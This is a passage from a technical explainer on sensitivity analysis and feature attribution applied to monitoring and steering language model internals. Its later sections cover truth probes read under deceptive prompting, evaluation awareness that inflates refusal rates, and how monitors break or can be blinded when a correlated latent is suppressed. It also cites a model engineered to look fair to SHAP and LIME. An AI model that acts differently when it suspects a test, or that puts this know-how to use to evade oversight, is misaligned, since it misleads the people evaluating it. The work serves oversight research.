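where $W$ is the part of $X_1$ that $X_2$ can't predict. $X_2$ and $W$ are independent, so the ordinary decomposition works again. It gives 81% of the variance to $X_2$ and 19% to $W$. If we start with $X_1$ instead and split $X_2$ into a predictable part and a remainder, $X_1$ gets 100% and the remainder of $X_2$ gets nothing.

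An input's full index measures the share of output variance attributed to it, including the part due to its correlation with other inputs. Its independent index excludes that part. $X_1$ has a full index of 1 and an independent index of 0.19, while $X_2$ has 0.81 and 0. In a model with interactions, each kind of index has a first-order and a total version, so each input has four indices.

Iooss and Prieur point out that the ordinary first-order index is the full first-order index, while the ordinary total index is the independent total index. A total index can be smaller than a first-order one because the first-order index includes the part of the input that is shared with other inputs, while the total index excludes it.

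An input with a high full index and an independent index of zero, such as $X_2$, clearly matters only through its correlations. But the indices don't add up to one and don't give a single ranking. Iooss and Prieur also find it cumbersome to compute them all, which requires knowing how each input is distributed given the others and repeating the rewriting with each input in first place.

A simpler response is to group correlated inputs and compute one index for the whole group. Here the group of $X_1$ and $X_2$ gets an index of 100%. That is correct, but an overseer can't use it to tell which of the two latents to suppress.

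### Shapley effects

Art Owen proposed the Shapley effect for sensitivity analysis in 2014, and Song, Nelson and Staum recommended it for dependent inputs two years later. The definition from the previous section still applies. If $X_1$ joins first, it explains all of the variance and $X_2$ adds nothing. If $X_2$ joins first, it explains 0.81 of the variance and $X_1$ adds the other 0.19. Averaging over the two orders gives 0.595 for $X_1$ and 0.405 for $X_2$.

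The shares still add up to one, but Shapley effects combine the contributions of the model's response and the inputs' dependence without separating them, as Hirono and Goda (2026) explain in *Coupled unbiased MCMC for estimating Shapley effects under dependent inputs*. An input that the model ignores can therefore get 40% of the variance, which Herin, Il Idrissi and colleagues (2022) call "Shapley's joke" in *Proportional marginal effects for global sensitivity analysis*.

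Correlation can have a large effect on how inputs rank. Cho and Joseph take $Y = X_1 + X_2$ and add inputs that the model doesn't use, for a total of $p$ perfectly correlated inputs. Each then has a Shapley effect of $1/p$, so adding enough redundant inputs would make $X_1$ and $X_2$ look negligible. This matters for learned dictionaries, where several latents may represent nearly the same concept.

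An unused input can even change the score of an input it isn't correlated with. Herin and colleagues took a version of the test function from earlier sections, in which $X_1$ and $X_3$ interact, and added an unused input $X_4$ correlated with $X_1$. As the correlation grew, the Shapley effect of $X_3$ changed too, because $X_4$ carried information about the interaction.

Correlation can also push a Shapley effect outside the range between the first-order and total indices. Iooss and Prieur's example is $Y = X_1 + X_2 X_3$, where only $X_1$ and $X_3$ are correlated. If all three inputs have variance 1 and the correlation is 0.7, $X_3$ has a first-order index of 0.245, a total index of 0.255 and a Shapley effect of 0.291. In such a case, an analyst can't use the first-order and total indices, which take less computation, as bounds on the Shapley effect.

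A Shapley effect near zero is still a good reason to fix an input, but a large effect doesn't show that the model uses it.

### Proportional marginal effects

Herin and colleagues wanted the inputs' shares of the variance to add up to one, with exogenous inputs getting a share of zero. Their proportional marginal effects (PME) still divide the variance among the inputs, but use a different rule to divide the part that the inputs share.

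In our example, the total indices give $X_1$ 0.19 and $X_2$ nothing. The remaining 0.81 is variance that either input could explain. The Shapley rule splits it equally, so each input gets another 0.405. PME splits it in proportion to what each input has already. $X_2$ has nothing, so $X_1$ gets all of it and ends up with 1. For two inputs the rule reduces to

$$\mathrm{PME}_i = \frac{T_i}{T_1 + T_2}$$

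With more inputs, PME averages over the orders in which inputs can join, as the Shapley effect does, but weights the orders differently. Each order's weight is inversely proportional to the product of the total indices of the groups formed as inputs join, so orders in which the least important inputs join first count most. Herin and colleagues prove that, if no input is an exact function of the others, PME gives exactly zero to every input in the largest exogenous group and more than zero to every other input.

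The result depends on the choice of indices as well as the proportional rule. Applying the same rule to first-order indices would give $X_2$ a share of $0.81/1.81 \approx 0.45$, even more than its Shapley effect. Total indices work because they are zero for inputs the model doesn't need.

PME also gives very little importance to inputs that the model barely uses. Cho and Joseph analyse $Y = X_1 + X_2 + 0.001\,X_3$, where $X_1$ and $X_3$ have a correlation of 0.9. $X_3$ has a Shapley effect of 0.2028 but a PME of 0.0000005.

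In less artificial cases, the two methods can rank the same inputs differently. Herin and colleagues simulated a robot arm with four segments, whose output was the distance from the shoulder to the tip. The segments' lengths were correlated with each other, and so were their angles. The first segment's length ranked first by both Shapley effect (35%) and PME (48%). The second segment's length ranked second by Shapley effect (18%), while its angle ranked second by PME (15%).

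PME has its own weakness when inputs are nearly interchangeable. Consider $Y = 2X_1 + X_2$ again, now with a correlation of 0.99. The Shapley effects are both about 0.50, but PME gives 0.8 and 0.2, as it would for independent inputs. The PME values stay the same for any correlation short of perfect, then jump to 0.5 each when it is perfect. At 0.99, PME divides the whole variance of $Y$ based on the 2% of each input's variance that the other can't predict, which an analyst with limited data would have trouble estimating.

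Noise makes this worse. Suppose the behaviour score is $X_1$ plus random error with variance 0.1, perhaps because a judge model's ratings vary. Knowing $X_1$ leaves a variance of 0.1, which a simple calculation would attribute to $X_2$. With $\rho = 0.9$, knowing $X_2$ leaves 0.29. The unused input $X_2$ would then get a share of $0.1/0.39$, or about 26%, instead of zero.

Cho and Joseph designed PRIME for noisy data of this kind. It first selects the inputs that appear to affect the average output, without assuming a particular form of model, and then computes PME for those alone. This also reduces the computation, because PME needs a total index for every group of inputs, and there are 1,023 groups for ten inputs and more than $10^{30}$ for a hundred.

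### The generalised functional ANOVA

Another response is to repair the decomposition itself. Charles Stone did this in 1994, and Giles Hooker restated it in 2007 as an optimisation problem. The resulting generalised functional ANOVA (analysis of variance) requires each term to be uncorrelated with every function of a smaller group of its own inputs, but not with every other term. This condition is called hierarchical orthogonality. The terms for $X_1$ and $X_2$ may then be correlated with each other, but their interaction term can't contain anything that a function of one input could express.

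The decomposition we began with breaks this rule, because its interaction term $-\rho X_2$ depends only on $X_2$. The decomposition $f_1 = X_1$, $f_2 = 0$, $f_{12} = 0$ satisfies the rule and describes the model correctly.

Until recently, analysts knew that such a decomposition existed for dependent continuous inputs but had no explicit formula for the functions that make up its terms. Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Functional ANOVA*, supply one. For each group of inputs $S$, they build the term from functions of the form

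$$\xi_S(x) \propto \frac{\prod_{j \in S} \phi_{m_j}(x_j)}{p_S(x_S)}$$

where $p_S$ is the joint density of the inputs in $S$, and each $\phi_m$ is a Legendre polynomial, one of a standard family of curves that average to zero between $-1$ and 1.

Dividing by the density $p_S$ makes $\xi_S$ hierarchically orthogonal. To check this, we multiply $\xi_S$ by a function of a smaller group of inputs and average over the inputs. Averaging weights the product by $p_S$, which cancels the denominator. The smaller group lacks at least one input in $S$, and the polynomial for that input integrates to zero, so the average is zero. An analyst can use ordinary regression to find how much of each function the model contains. In the datasets and models that Ferrere and colleagues tried, single-input and pairwise effects usually captured most of the variance.

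The construction requires continuous inputs that stay within fixed bounds. Their joint density must lie between two positive constants everywhere inside those bounds, so that every combination of values is possible. Our normal inputs would meet these conditions only if we cut off their tails, and latents that are exactly zero on most tokens don't meet them.

For inputs with a few discrete values, such as latents that we treat as on or off, *Exact Functional ANOVA Decomposition for Categorical Inputs Models* (Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar formula that divides by probabilities. It works for any pattern of dependence, but the answer is unique only if every combination of input values can occur. The full calculation is feasible for up to about 10,000 combinations, or 13 on-off features.

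Missing combinations of inputs can make different models indistinguishable. If $X_1$ and $X_2$ were always equal, for example, $Y = X_1$ and $Y = X_2$ would both fit every observation, and no decomposition of the observed behaviour could show which input the model had used. Ferrere and colleagues say in their earlier work on binary inputs that no canonical choice exists in such cases. They add a penalty to the regression that favours simple decompositions, so the result partly reflects the analyst's preference for simplicity.

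The generalised decomposition can also give shares that are negative or exceed 100%. For $Y = 2X_1 + X_2$ with a correlation of $-0.9$, the terms are $2X_1$ and $X_2$, with variances 4 and 1. They partly cancel, so the variance of $Y$ is only 1.4. If we give each input the variance of its term plus the covariance between the two terms, which is $-1.8$, $X_1$ gets 157% of the variance of $Y$ and $X_2$ gets $-57\%$. The decomposition is more useful for describing what a function does than for ranking its inputs.

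### Conditional or independent draws

Researchers who explain individual predictions have argued over the same problem. SHAP, a popular method by Lundberg and Lee, applies the Shapley rule to a single prediction. The value of a set of features is the model's average output when those features keep their actual values and random draws replace the rest. The dispute is over which distribution to draw from.

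Conditional draws use only values consistent with the kept features, so if $X_2$ is kept and high, the draws for $X_1$ tend to be high too. Independent draws ignore the kept features, so the remaining features keep their usual correlations with each other but not with the kept ones.

Suppose $X_1$ and $X_2$ are both 1, so the output is 1, and the average output is 0. With conditional draws, keeping $X_2$ raises the expected output to 0.9. $X_2$ contributes 0.9 if it is added first and nothing if it is added second, so its Shapley value is 0.45 and that of $X_1$ is 0.55. With independent draws, keeping $X_2$ doesn't change the expected output, so the Shapley values are 1 for $X_1$ and 0 for $X_2$.

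Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, defend independent draws with a causal argument. They distinguish a property of something in the world from the number that someone feeds into the algorithm. Properties in the world may cause one another in complicated ways, but the output depends only on the numbers fed in. To find the effect of one number, we set it by hand and leave the others as they would have been. In the notation of causal inference,

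$$E[Y \mid do(X_T = x_T)] = E[f(x_T, X_{\sim T})]$$

where $T$ is the set of features we keep, and the average on the right uses the ordinary distribution of the rest. Observing a high $X_2$ is evidence that $X_1$ is high, but setting $X_2$ high doesn't make $X_1$ high. Lundberg and Lee had treated independent draws as a convenient approximation to conditional ones. Janzing and colleagues argue that the approximation was the right quantity all along.

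The main objection to independent draws is that they create impossible inputs. *Variable importance without impossible data* (Mase, Owen and Seiler, 2022) gives examples such as people who graduated from high school before they were born and patients whose systolic blood pressure is below their diastolic. A model's output on such inputs may be meaningless, because nothing in its training determined it.

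In *Please Stop Permuting Features*, Hooker and Mentch (2019) use a setup almost identical to our example. They generated data in which $Y$ was $X_1$ plus a little noise and $X_2$ was irrelevant, with a correlation of 0.9 between the inputs. They then trained a random forest, which averages many decision trees, on 200 points. The forest's predictions correctly depended on $X_1$ alone where there were data, but depended on both inputs where one was high and the other low, regions with almost no data. Shuffling $X_2$ moves many points into those sparse regions, so $X_2$ looks important.

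The forest, as a mathematical function, does depend on $X_2$, so the score isn't strictly wrong. But it depends on $X_2$ mainly for inputs that hardly ever occur, and most people don't want to know about those. The problem arises when the inputs are correlated and the model is flexible. In a larger simulation, Hooker and Mentch found that random forests and neural networks both exaggerated the importance of correlated inputs, while linear models did not. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, offer replacements for free shuffling that reduce or eliminate this extrapolation.

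Impossible inputs also let a dishonest developer hide a model's unfairness. Slack and others, cited by Mase and colleagues, built a model that made unfair predictions on real data but behaved differently on the artificial inputs that explanation methods use. Such a model could look fair under both SHAP and LIME, another leading method.

Conditional draws avoid impossible inputs, but they require a model of how the features vary together, as *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) points out. This model is hard to estimate, and errors in it will affect the scores. Mase and colleagues do without one by using only real observations. Their method, cohort Shapley, averages the predictions for subjects who resemble the target on the features kept, so the analyst has to decide what counts as similar.

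Conditional methods also credit features that the model ignores, and some researchers want this. Mase and colleagues studied an algorithm that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. Race was not among its inputs, but someone investigating discrimination needs a method that can detect whether other inputs stand in for race. A method that draws inputs independently would always give race a score of zero, because the algorithm does not use it.

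Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the choice depends on the application, and they test one case of each kind. In the first, they trained a model to predict loan defaults and asked which features an applicant should change. They ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value and replaced up to ten of them with the average value. The predicted risk fell much further when the ranking came from independent draws. This result is almost guaranteed, because the test changes features by hand, which is what independent draws simulate. The test is still the right one for an applicant who wants a different decision.

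In the second, they used real measurements of 1,000 genes and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They trained a sparse model, which tends to use only one gene from a correlated group, and that gene may not be one that affects the response. Conditional draws spread credit over the whole group and recovered more of the 40 genes than independent draws did. Independent draws recovered more of them when the model spread its weights over correlated genes than when it was sparse. This suggests that conditional draws partly made up for the sparse model's arbitrary selection of genes.

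A third option is to use a causal diagram of the features. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) proposes scores for a feature's total effect, split into a direct part and an indirect part that passes through other features. In our example, $X_2$ would get indirect credit if it caused $X_1$, but none if a third variable caused both. Latents at the same layer and token fit the second case, since they are all computed from the same earlier activations and none causes another. For these latents, the causal scores match those computed from independent draws.

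The same choice affects ablation scores. Suppose we replace $X_1$ with a random value and take half the average squared change in $Y$ as its score. The score is 1 if we draw the replacement from the ordinary distribution of $X_1$, but 0.19 if we draw it from the distribution of $X_1$ given the current $X_2$. Two investigators could therefore report a "total index" for the same feature and differ by a factor of about five. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) recommends that every paper with Shapley attributions state which version it computes, and ablation studies should do the same.

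### Which index for which purpose

| Purpose | Suitable measure | $X_1$ | $X_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the behaviour by reading one feature | First-order index | 1 | 0.81 |
| Find what one feature adds to readings of all the others | Total index | 0.19 | 0 |
| Find features that the model doesn't use | PME | 1 | 0 |
| Predict the effect of overwriting a feature | Ablation score with independent draws | 1 | 0 |
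| Survey everything connected with the behaviour | Shapley effect | 0.595 | 0.405 |

PME and independent draws agree in this example but can disagree elsewhere. In Hooker and Mentch's forest, independent draws would give $X_2$ credit for its effect on predictions in the empty regions, while PME would weight those regions by how often they occur.

Herin and colleagues recommend using PME and Shapley effects together. If an input has a PME of zero and a substantial Shapley effect, the model does not use it, but it carries information about the output. Both measures come from the same set of total indices, so computing the second takes no further model runs.

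Of the four settings described earlier, variance cutting is most affected by correlation, because the output variance that remains depends on how we fix an input. If we select only prompts where $X_2$ has a certain value, $X_1$ also varies less, and 81% of the variance disappears. If we overwrite $X_2$ with that value while the model runs, $X_1$ is unaffected and all of the variance remains. An overseer therefore can't use the first-order index of 0.81 to predict how much variance suppressing $X_2$ would remove.

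No single number can work for all these purposes, because the same feature should score differently depending on the purpose. $X_2$ should score 0.81 for monitoring, since it is a good warning sign, but 0 for suppression. With two inputs, the Shapley effect is always halfway between the first-order and total indices, so its value here is 0.405, which is too low for monitoring and too high for suppression.

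## Correlated concepts inside language models

In the previous section, we assumed that a fraud latent and a money latent had a correlation of 0.9. Inside a language model, the source of that correlation determines what happens when someone changes one of the latents.

### Three sources of one correlation

The most obvious reason two latents are correlated is that the same prompt drives both, so they rise and fall together even if neither affects the other.

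Features can also form a causal chain. Each layer computes its activations from those of earlier layers, so a later layer may compute a latent for fraud partly from an earlier one for money.

Finally, the directions of two features can overlap, since a network with more concepts than dimensions can't keep them all at right angles. Suppose the activation vector is $a = f_1 d_1 + f_2 d_2$, where $f_1$ and $f_2$ are the amounts of fraud and money, and $d_1$ and $d_2$ are directions of length one with $d_1 \cdot d_2 = c$. If we measure each concept by projecting onto its direction, we get

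$$a \cdot d_1 = f_1 + c f_2, \qquad a \cdot d_2 = f_2 + c f_1$$

Each measurement contains some of the other concept. Even if $f_1$ and $f_2$ vary independently with equal variance, the two measurements have a correlation of $2c/(1+c^2)$, which is 0.9 when $c$ is about 0.63.

Now let the output $Y$ equal the fraud measurement, as before, and raise the money measurement by one unit.

| Source of the 0.9 correlation | Change in $Y$ |
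|---|---|
| The prompt activates both | 0 |
| Money comes first and helps to compute fraud | 0.9 |
| Fraud comes first and helps to compute money | 0 |
| The directions overlap | 0.63 |

Recorded activations alone usually can't show why two features are correlated, because different causal structures can produce the same correlation. *Causal Shapley Values* describes four causal structures that give two features the same joint distribution. Ordinary Shapley values with conditional draws are identical for all four. The network's architecture rules out some structures, since a feature can only affect later layers and later tokens, but the investigator usually has to intervene on the features to distinguish the rest.

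### Common causes

Sensitivity analysis can partly account for common causes by using the full and independent indices described earlier. *Fairness seen as Global Sensitivity Analysis* (2021) applies them to the fairness of algorithms. But the money latent has a full index of 0.81 and an independent index of 0 both when it shares a cause with fraud and when it comes first in a chain, where changing it would change the output.

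A more direct remedy is to choose the prompts. An investigator can remove the correlation due to topic by writing some prompts about money without fraud and others about fraud without money. The ordinary indices are then usable again.

Attributing a decision to one concept requires knowing which correlated concepts to separate it from. In *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024) ask whether a model refuses a request because it represents the request as toxic or because the request has superficial correlates of toxicity, such as a mention of a demographic group. A refusal based on toxicity itself is much more likely to generalise safely than one based on these correlates. Some correlates are nearly inseparable. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) describes a probe that identifies grammatical categories with 85% accuracy but may be detecting individual words instead,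 because many words occur almost exclusively in one category.

### Causal chains and mediation

When features form a causal chain, an overseer may want to know how much of an early feature's effect passes through a particular later one, which statisticians call a mediator. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020) applied mediation analysis to gender bias in language models, splitting effects into direct and indirect ones.

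Let $X$ be the early feature, $Z(X)$ the later feature that the network computes from it, and $Y(X, Z)$ the behaviour score. If $X$ changes from $x$ to $x'$, the two effects are

$$\text{direct} = Y(x', Z(x)) - Y(x, Z(x)), \qquad \text{indirect} = Y(x, Z(x')) - Y(x, Z(x))$$

To measure the direct effect, we change $X$ but hold $Z$ at its old value. To measure the indirect effect, we leave $X$ alone and give $Z$ the value it would have had if $X$ had changed. A medical researcher can't observe a patient who has taken a drug but still has the blood pressure of an untreated patient. In a network, though, we can create the equivalent combination by overwriting an activation.

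For example, let $Z = 0.9X$ and $Y = Z + 0.5X$. Raising $X$ from 0 to 1 has a direct effect of 0.5 and an indirect effect of 0.9, which add up to the total effect of 1.4. But the two don't always add up to the total. If $Z = X$ and $Y = XZ$, the total effect is 1, but the direct and indirect effects are both 0, because $Y$ stays at 0 unless both $X$ and $Z$ rise to 1. This is the AND function again, so interactions are a problem for mediation analysis too.

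Janzing, Blöbaum and colleagues (2020) also give a version for variance in *Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions*, which separates what each variable adds from what it inherits from its causes. Saha, Rathore and colleagues (2025), in *On Measuring Intrinsic Causal Attributions in Deep Neural Networks*, adapt the idea to neural networks and relate it to Sobol' indices. They give the example of a relay race in which runner A hands over late to runner B, who hands over even later to runner C. B's intrinsic contribution to C's late finish is only the delay that B added.

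To calculate these contributions, we write each feature as a function of independent noise terms, one per feature, and divide the output variance among those terms. For our two latents, this is Mara and Tarantola's rewriting again, with $W$ as the part of fraud that can't be predicted from money. The causal order now determines which of the two answers to use. Money gets 81% of the variance if it comes first and 0% if fraud does.

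Saha and colleagues apply the method to a network's inputs and assume that the causal graph omits no common causes. That assumption is hard to satisfy for internal features. The prompt determines every activation, so $W$ represents everything else in the prompt that bears on fraud, rather than true noise, and it is probably correlated with money too.

### Overlapping directions

Sensitivity analysis has no index designed for overlapping directions, because it assumes that an analyst can change one input without changing another. But adding the money direction to the activations also changes the fraud measurement. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls such features entangled and cites earlier work in which steering a model towards positive sentiment also made it refuse fewer harmful requests.

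Correlated concepts often have overlapping directions. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained small autoencoders to compress and reconstruct records of which of 10,000 common words appeared in passages from Wikipedia. When compression was severe, or when training penalised large weights, words that tended to appear together got overlapping directions. The presence of "December" then helped to reconstruct "Christmas". These were toy networks, but if language models do the same, a common cause in the training text would tend to produce both correlation and overlapping directions.

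Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, tested whether the angle between two concepts' directions predicts how much steering one concept affects the other. In three open models with up to 12 billion parameters, they steered about 50 behaviours per model, such as thoroughness, at five strengths each, and had a judge model score every answer on 67 behaviours. Between 33% and 50% of the behaviour pairs they tested showed a significant side effect. The similarity of the directions explained at most 23% of the variation in these effects.

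Similarity between two concepts can't fully predict the side effects of steering, because it is the same in both directions and side effects often aren't. Among pairs where steering towards each concept significantly affected the other, 18% to 26% had effects of opposite sign. In Gemma 3 4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, while steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Similarity to the refusal direction also showed no positive correlation with the measured effect on refusal, so a small overlap with that direction is not evidence that steering is safe.

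The way behaviours vary together in ordinary answers may be an equally poor guide to how they change together under steering. A single pattern, mostly a trade-off between elaborate and terse answers, explained about 64% of the variance in the steering effects. In unsteered answers, the main pattern explained at most 10% of the variance.

Perpendicular directions can also affect each other because later layers are non-linear. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) describes two such directions in Gemma 2 2B that both influence refusal. Ablating either one weakened the other's presence in later layers.

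Ong and colleagues had more success when they took later layers into account. They used unsteered text to learn how a change at one layer typically carries through to a later one, then applied probes to the result. This method correctly predicted whether a large side effect would be an increase or a decrease in 68% to 78% of the cases it flagged. It is useful for deciding what to test, but still makes many errors.

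### Taking a truth probe apart

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, examined how far the features a probe reads differ from those that drive behaviour in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They gave the model factual statements, told it to answer deceptively, and recorded whether it replied "True" or "False". Their probe, a direction in the activations that separates true statements from false ones, scored a random true statement above a random false one 98% of the time.

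They used an SAE with 16,384 latents at the same layer and ranked the latents in two ways. The first ranking was by alignment with the probe, $|w \cdot d_i|$, where $w$ is the probe's direction and $d_i$ is the latent's. The second was by the average size of the behaviour score's gradient with respect to the latent's activation. The behaviour score is the logit of "True" minus the logit of "False".

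The rankings had little in common. Their top 100s shared 12 latents, compared with about one expected by chance, and their top 200s shared 22, compared with about two. The rank correlation over all latents was 0.10.

Tiwari and colleagues then ablated three equal-sized sets of latents: some that were high in both rankings, some that were high only in the probe's ranking, and some chosen at random. Ablating the shared latents flipped the answer on up to 27% of statements, compared with 6% for the probe-only latents and 1% for the random ones.

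The 27% came from a set of 54 shared latents, and smaller sets flipped fewer answers. When the researchers chose the latents on half of the data and tested them on the other half, 28 shared latents flipped 12.2% of answers and 28 probe-only latents flipped 8.5%. The three groups stayed in the same order, but the gap was much narrower than you would expect from the 27% figure.

A comparison of sets of 16 latents explains more about why the probe's ranking did badly.

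| Latents ablated | Answers flipped | Relative shift in the probe's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Largest contributions to the probe, counting activity | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| High in both rankings | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Most aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Largest gradients | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.00 |

The gradient ranking did no better than the probe's. Unlike Dupre la Tour and Mossing's score, both rankings leave out how active a latent is, and ablating an inactive latent changes nothing. When Tiwari and colleagues selected latents by their contribution to the probe's reading, which depends on both activity and alignment, the resulting set flipped the most answers. So the probe did contain information about what drives the answer, but alignment alone was not enough to find it.

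The probe-only latents resemble $X_2$, the money latent that predicts the output without affecting it, but only loosely. They do move the probe much more than the answer. However, we defined $X_2$ by its correlation with a feature the model uses, whereas this ranking measures the alignment of directions, and a latent can align with the probe yet hardly ever be active. The probe-only latents also had some effect on the output, flipping about six times as many answers as random ones. And the probe as a whole was reading something the model uses, since removing its entire direction flipped 18% of answers. A closer test would measure how well each latent predicts the answer across prompts and compare that with the effect of ablating it.

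The shared latents also drive something narrower than "deception". In a test on 800 statements, ablating 16 of these latents changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only four the other way. Accuracy fell from 40% to 33%, so the ablation made the model say "False" more often without making it more honest. All of these results come from one layer of one model.

### Evaluation awareness and refusal

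Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before answering, and sometimes they write that a request looks like a test. Researchers call this verbalised evaluation awareness. Feng, Minegishi and colleagues studied it in the open model QwQ-32B (*Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal Through Neuron-Level Intervention*, 2026). On a benchmark of harmful requests, the model refused about 94% of the time after writing such a remark and about 57% otherwise.

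A model may behave better because it recognises that it is being tested. If so, safety tests would overstate how safe it is in ordinary use. Earlier steering experiments seemed to support this explanation, because weakening evaluation awareness also reduced refusals. But the steering direction might have overlapped with the refusal direction, in which case steering could have reduced refusals without acting through evaluation awareness.

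Feng and colleagues looked for neurons whose activity differed between the model's sentences about being tested and the rest of its reasoning. When they held these neurons at their average activity, those sentences almost disappeared and refusals fell. Refusals fell even on questions where the model had not originally written any such sentences, so their disappearance could not fully explain the drop in refusals.

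They distinguish three pathways from these neurons to refusal. The neurons could affect it through the written remark, through awareness that the model has but does not write down, or by contributing directly to the direction that represents refusal. To separate them, the researchers compared three refusal rates on the same questions: $\rho_A$ for the normal model, $\rho_B$ with the neurons held at their average, and $\rho_C$ with the same change except for its component along the refusal direction. The total change is then

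$$\rho_B - \rho_A = \Delta_{\text{remark}} + \Delta_{\text{no remark}} + (\rho_B - \rho_C)$$

The first two terms sum to $\rho_C - \rho_A$, split by whether the normal model had written a remark. The last term is the effect of the refusal component, because the two interventions differ only in that component.

In one version of the experiment, the refusal rate was 59.7% normally, 54.0% with the full change and 57.3% with the refusal component preserved. The component accounted for 3.3 points of the 5.7-point fall. Across three versions, it explained 48% to 57% of the fall, although the estimate for the smallest set of neurons was very imprecise. Written awareness explained 4% to 10%, with confidence intervals that included zero. The remaining 39% to 47% is an upper limit for unwritten awareness, because it also includes the effects of any other internal changes.

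The share for written awareness is small partly because only about 8% of the answers contained a remark, and partly because removing the remark seems to have made little extra difference. In the version with the figures above, the shares imply that refusals fell by about 3 percentage points among answers that had contained a remark and by about 2.4 points among those that had not, before counting the refusal component. Written awareness was therefore at most a weak cause of refusal, even though it predicted refusal strongly.

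The shares depend somewhat on the order of the comparison. Feng and colleagues measured the refusal component after all the other changes were in place. If the pathways interact, removing that component first could give a different share, just as a feature's contribution to a group depends on which features are already in it. Their method may also miss some directions that affect refusal, and part of the remaining share would then belong to the direct pathway as well.

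An investigator could correctly find that neurons labeled "evaluation awareness" affect refusal, and the label could be correct too, but it would still be wrong to attribute the whole effect to evaluation awareness if some of those neurons also carry refusal. A few such neurons can be enough. Among the 30,000 neurons most associated with evaluation awareness, 111 were strongly aligned with the refusal direction, about four times as many as in comparable random sets. An overseer who suppressed the evaluation-awareness neurons to see how a model behaves when it doesn't suspect a test would also weaken refusal itself, which could make the model look more dangerous than it is in ordinary use.

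### Reading a behaviour and driving it

In the previous section, the money latent scored 0.81 for monitoring and 0 for suppression. We can call the first a reading score, which measures how well a feature predicts the behaviour across prompts, and the second a driving score, which measures how much the behaviour changes when we change the feature. The driving score of 0 assumes that the two latents share a cause or that the fraud latent is causally upstream of the money latent. A feature that is equally active on every prompt can't predict the behaviour because it never varies, but removing it might remove the behaviour.

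A feature used for monitoring needs only a high reading score, so an overseer can use the money latent to select answers for review even though it has no effect on them. To prevent the advice, an overseer needs a feature with a high driving score and has to check what else that feature affects.

Confusing the two can do more harm than just wasting a repair. If an overseer suppresses the money latent, the fraudulent advice continues but the monitor stops detecting it. Something similar could happen with the truth probe. Ablating the 16 latents most aligned with the probe changed its reading three times as much as ablating the 16 shared latents, but flipped only half as many answers, so anyone who judged these repairs by the probe would have preferred the less effective one.

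### When a monitor stops working

A reading score depends on the prompts as well as the network. If the money latent's correlation with fraud falls from 0.9 to 0.5 after deployment, its reading score falls from 0.81 to 0.25, even though the network has not changed. In a banking assistant, almost every prompt would activate the money latent, so the monitor would mostly produce false alarms. It would also miss a request to forge a medical certificate if the request never mentioned money.

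The source of a correlation affects how easily it breaks. A correlation due to a common cause can disappear as soon as users ask about different things. If the monitored feature helps compute the feature that drives the behaviour, that connection survives a change of topic, though other influences may become more important. Overlap between directions stays fixed until someone retrains the model, but the correlation it produces still depends on how much each concept varies.

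Correlations can even change within one conversation. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) reports that information a model represents as factual at the start can be represented as non-factual by the end, and vice versa. The changes mostly affect information relevant to the conversation, while generic facts keep their usual representation. An overseer who checked a truth probe only on generic facts could miss these changes. Steering along such a direction can also have very different effects at different points in the conversation, so a driving score measured at one point may not hold at another.

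Interventions can break a monitor as well. If an overseer suppresses the fraud latent, the money latent will stay active on the same prompts, and a monitor that reads it will keep raising alarms about answers that are now harmless. The overseer should therefore remeasure the monitor's accuracy after every repair, and regularly on recent prompts, by comparing its readings with the model's answers. For a rare behaviour, this requires the same large samples as estimating the failure rate, so a monitor could be wrong for some time before anyone had seen enough failures to notice.

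## The choice of input distribution

A monitor's reading score can fall when the prompts change, even if the network stays the same. Every index in sensitivity analysis can change in this way, because it depends on both the function and the distribution of the function's inputs.

The AND function from earlier shows how large the effect can be. Suppose the behaviour score is 1 when two independent features are both on and 0 otherwise, and each feature is on with probability $p$. The score is 1 with probability $p^2$, so its variance is $p^2(1-p^2)$. If we know $X_1$, the average score is $pX_1$, which has variance $p^3(1-p)$. The first-order index is therefore

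$$S_1 = \frac{p^3(1-p)}{p^2(1-p^2)} = \frac{p}{1+p}$$

and similar steps give a total index of $1/(1+p)$.

| Probability that each feature is on | First-order index | Total index | Share of variance due to the interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9% | 91% | 82% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 67% | 33% |
| 0.9 | 47% | 53% | 5% |

AND looks almost additive when its input features are common, but when they are rare, nearly all the variance comes from their interaction. Latents are usually much rarer than the features in the first row. If two independent latents were each active on one token in 100,000, each would have a first-order index of about 0.001%, even though the behaviour requires both.

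### How far an index can move

Sensitivity analysts often choose the input distribution on little evidence, for example by letting every input vary uniformly within 30% of its best estimate. They can check the result by repeating the analysis with other distributions, but they have to choose the alternatives themselves, and each may require new model runs. *Robustness of the Sobol' indices to distributional uncertainty* (Hart and Gremaud, 2018) presents a method that automatically looks for the alternative that would change the result most, using only existing model runs.

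A sensitivity index can be treated as a function of the input density. Its derivative then shows how the index would change if a particular region of the input space became more probable. To raise the index, the analyst divides the space into boxes, increases the density in boxes where that raises the index, decreases it in the others, and rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. Reversing these changes lowers the index. The analyst then reweights the existing runs by the ratio of the new density to the old, as in importance sampling, and recomputes every index. Larger changes make the reweighted estimates noisier, so one suggestion is to stop when the sampling error has grown by half.

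This version perturbs the joint distribution, so it can create correlations between inputs. *Robustness of the Sobol' indices to marginal distribution uncertainty* (Hart and Gremaud, 2018) introduces a second version, designed for independent inputs, that perturbs each input's distribution separately.

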